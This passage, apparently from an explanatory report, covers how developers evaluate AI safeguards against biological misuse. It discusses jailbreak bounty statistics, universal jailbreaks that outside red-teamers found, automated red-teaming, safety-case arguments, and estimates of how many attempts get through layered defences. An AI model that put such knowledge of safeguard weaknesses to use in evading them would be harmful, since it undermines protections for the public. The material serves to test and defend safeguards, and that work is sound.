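The final system has the lowest rate, but all four intervals overlap. Even if it were as vulnerable as the oldest system in the table, red-teamers would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions after testing the second system, so the later results aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

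### What zero successes can show

The rule that gave an upper limit of 3/n for false positive rates also applies to attacks that never succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound is

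p ≈ 3/n

With no complete success in 198,000 attempts, the bound is about 0.0015%, or one attempt in 66,000.

The attempts weren't a random sample of what misusers will try, so that figure is less reassuring than it would otherwise be. They also weren't independent. Red-teamers learn from each failure, so their chance of success changes as they work, and many attempts are small variations on the same idea. In this exercise they averaged about 114 attempts an hour, which suggests that many were quick variations or came from scripts.

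Counting people instead of attempts gives a much weaker bound. Cunningham and colleagues don't give the number of participants, but if there were 100, and each had the same independent chance of success, up to 3% of similar people could succeed with similar effort. Counting hours gives a bound of one complete success per 579 hours. At that rate, 100 misusers who each spent 30 hours would find about five methods between them. If one of them published a method, it could be enough for all of them.

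The rule can fail badly, as the third system in the table shows. Participants made 569,000 attempts without getting all eight questions answered, which would put the upper bound at one in 190,000. Yet Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Automation has since made such searches faster. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic describes testing an automated red-teaming system on eight bounty questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. In all 24 combinations, the system matched or beat the best human submission, and it took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounty. The human bounty results therefore understated what a well-equipped attacker could achieve. Anthropic doesn't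 say in the update how much harmful detail the best attacks produced, so the result doesn't mean that the classifiers failed completely.

Red-teaming can prove that safeguards have a weakness, but not that they have none. Unlike a benchmark, it also gives an estimate of how long skilled, well-paid people need to get past them.

### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from a British defence standard and distinguishes two kinds of case for misuse. A developer can argue that a model isn't capable of giving dangerous help or, if it is, that safeguards control the risk. Only the second argument needs evidence about classifiers.

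The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for gathering that evidence. First, the developer states what the safeguards must prevent and who might attempt it. Second, it lists the safeguards. Third, it documents how well they work, using third parties to collect or check the evidence. Fourth, it plans regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards after release. Fifth, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and ideally shares its reasoning with outside reviewers.

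Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show what a complete argument might look like for an imaginary developer. Its main claim is that the AI assistant doesn't raise the expected harm above a threshold T. Three further claims support it:

- The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one known path to harm.
- With the safeguards in place, the added risk on that path stays below T.
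- The safeguards remain in place and effective for as long as people can use the assistant.

Most of the work goes into supporting the second claim. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the path, and red-teamers try to get answers to as many as possible. The developer records how many requests each person completes against the hours spent. When a red-teamer would have lost an account, the developer tells them and adds time to their total, since an actual ban would interrupt the test. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

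Clymer and colleagues also want red-teamers to be more skilled on average than the novices they stand in for. The red-teamers should earn bonuses for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the developer, because a shareholder might want the model to pass.

The developer then converts hours into risk with an "uplift model":

risk = a × D × average chance of success per attempt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The chance of success depends on how long the person keeps trying. If someone can make Q useful requests per month with an unguarded assistant, r requests take r/Q months. Safeguards add E(r), the time needed to evade them for those r requests, so

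chance of success after r/Q + E(r) months with safeguards = chance after r/Q months without them

Suppose a novice with an unguarded assistant needs three months to reach a 5% chance of success and has almost no chance before that. Evading safeguards adds two months. Suppose also that ten people start each year, and that half would persist for three months but only a fifth for five. Safeguards then reduce the expected number of successes from 10 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.25 a year to 10 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10. If 0.04 successes a year would be expected without AI, the safeguarded assistant adds 0.06. These numbers are invented, and the developer would need experts to estimate most of them.

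The calculation depends heavily on each user having to find their own way past the safeguards. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, E(r) drops to almost nothing for all users. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with example values and found that risk took three months to pass the threshold. Their hypothetical developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month, which would be soon enough. They acknowledge that the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, because the damage could come before any fix.

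### How developers argue that safeguards are sufficient

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report makes a similar argument in words. It assumes that a non-expert building a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic therefore worries most about jailbreaks that work across a whole subject and leave the model's abilities largely intact. In its view, a jailbreak that works only briefly, or makes the answers much worse, would be little help with such a long project.

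Anthropic had estimated that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February 2026 it knew of no such jailbreak since the launch of its upgraded classifiers in May 2025. Its bounty programme and outside red-teamers had found private ones, and Anthropic admits that fixing these took longer than it had hoped. This significantly weakens the argument, because a case like Clymer and colleagues' relies partly on fast responses to keep risk below the threshold.

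Limiting working jailbreaks to one day in ten may also offer less protection than it seems to. A six-month project would include about 18 days with a working jailbreak, and a misuser could easily ask dozens of questions on one of them. The argument therefore relies on new problems arising in the laboratory after the jailbreak has stopped working. Anthropic says it is unsure whether someone could get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. It says it has less confidence in its safeguards in that case, though they should still reduce the risk.

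The report also considers misusers who find or buy a private jailbreak, exploit a trusted user's exemption, or steal the model itself. Anthropic judges these routes less likely, mostly on qualitative grounds. It concludes that it has made a strong enough case that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

Later in the year, it came to light that the blocking classifiers had not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The classifiers' sensitivity on that traffic was zero, for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks. The February report, published during this period, describes regular checks that the classifiers work consistently across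 three serving platforms. The episode shows why Clymer and colleagues treat keeping safeguards in place as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

System cards tend to argue more briefly. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that red-teaming suggested breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Readers can't compare that phrase with a threshold or another company's result. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It asks companies to publish results on shared benchmarks, including false positive rates, and to assess each major way of accessing a model separately. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) says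 that companies rarely test a model both with and without its safeguards. Without both results, nobody can tell whether a model gave a safe answer because its safeguards worked or because it wasn't capable of giving a harmful one.

Evidence from real use is also incomplete, because it includes only the misuse that developers detect. Anthropic (2026) reports that between December 2025 and August 2026 it disrupted misuse in seven areas, including biology. Only one of the cases, which involved illicit copying, concerned its Fable or Mythos models. This could mean that the stronger safeguards on those models deterred misusers, or that Anthropic failed to detect some misuse.

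### One design from start to finish

Suppose 100 people make a serious attempt to misuse a model for a biological weapon. The numbers are assumed, and they count whole attempts, not single prompts. The model's refusals stop 60. A classifier with 90% sensitivity on a benchmark checks what remains, and DNA suppliers screen orders with software that detects 97% of dangerous sequences. Multiplying the published rates gives

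100 × 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.12 attempts

The 90% came from a benchmark that included many requests the model would have refused anyway. On requests that get past refusals, the classifier catches only 80%, so 8 attempts remain instead of 4. And suppliers that screen account for only 80% of the DNA supply. If misusers order from suppliers in proportion to their share of that supply, screening stops 0.97 × 0.80 = 77.6% of the remaining attempts. The corrected result is

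100 × 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.224 = 1.8 attempts

This is 15 times the first estimate. The lower classifier sensitivity doubles the number of remaining attempts, and the missing coverage multiplies it by about 7.5. Of the 1.8 attempts that remain, 1.6 go through suppliers that don't screen at all.

Both calculations still assume that every attempt needs a DNA order, that misusers don't seek out suppliers that skip screening, and that nobody has a universal jailbreak. The lower rows of the table drop these assumptions one at a time.

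| Assumptions | Left after refusals | Left after the classifier | Left after order screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rates | 40 | 4 | 0.12 |
| Classifier corrected | 40 | 8 | 0.24 |
| Supplier coverage corrected | 40 | 4 | 0.90 |
| Both corrected | 40 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Both corrected; half of the attempts need no order | 40 | 8 | 4.9 |
| Both corrected; misusers always find a supplier that doesn't screen | 40 | 8 | 8.0 |
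| Both corrected; one misuser in ten has a universal jailbreak | 46 | 17.2 | 3.9 |

The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. In the corrected chain, 8% of attempts get past the chat safeguards. If 8% were instead the chance that a single try succeeds, and blocked people could try ten times with independent chances, about 57% would get through at least once. But if they needed ten separate answers, each with an independent 8% chance, almost nobody would get all ten. Neither assumption is realistic, because one good method can work for many answers. Developers mostly measure sensitivity on individual prompts, so they can't use those rates directly in a calculation about whole attempts.

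Most attempts that get past every safeguard would probably still fail for lack of skill, materials or patience. A developer would therefore have to estimate how many attempts people make each year, how many of those that get past the safeguards would succeed, and how much damage each success would do. It would then subtract the harm that the same people could have caused without the model.

### For and against putting a number on the risk

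Clymer and colleagues think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. One advantage is that the developer can calculate where improvement would help most. In the corrected design, perfect detection at the suppliers that already screen would lower the remaining attempts only from 1.8 to 1.6, while raising coverage from 80% to 95% would lower them to 0.6. The developer can see this without knowing exactly how well refusals or the classifier work, because both changes act on the attempts that get past them.

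A written calculation is also easier to criticise than the word "low", which depends on similar assumptions that readers can't see. Someone who disagrees that screening covers 80% of supply can change that figure and see the effect.

The best argument against such numbers is that nobody has good data for the most important inputs. Researchers have no record of real attacks with synthetic DNA that they could use to estimate success rates, and misusers will respond to whatever safeguards they meet. If 30% to 60% of attempts get past refusals, the classifier misses 10% to 40% of those, and screening covers 60% to 90% of supply, the number of attempts left could be anywhere from 0.4 to 10. A published figure of 1.8 would look far more precise than that, and readers might repeat it without the range.

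Cautious assumptions can also distort the result. Doubling the estimated share that gets past each of the three layers would make the final figure eight times as high. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and needlessly burdening companies.

The developer also has a financial interest in a low result, and it usually chooses both the inputs and the threshold. Outside review can help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined a different part of Anthropic's February report, on AI systems automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the trust with the power to request an external review of the August report hadn't done so.

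A developer can sometimes decide whether to release even when the estimated range is wide. If the range is 0.4 to 10 remaining attempts per 100, a developer that could accept 20 would release, and one that could accept only 0.1 would not. With a limit of 2, the decision would depend on inputs the developer hasn't measured well. It could then pay for better red-teaming or data on supplier coverage before release, or restrict the riskiest biology help to vetted users in the meantime.
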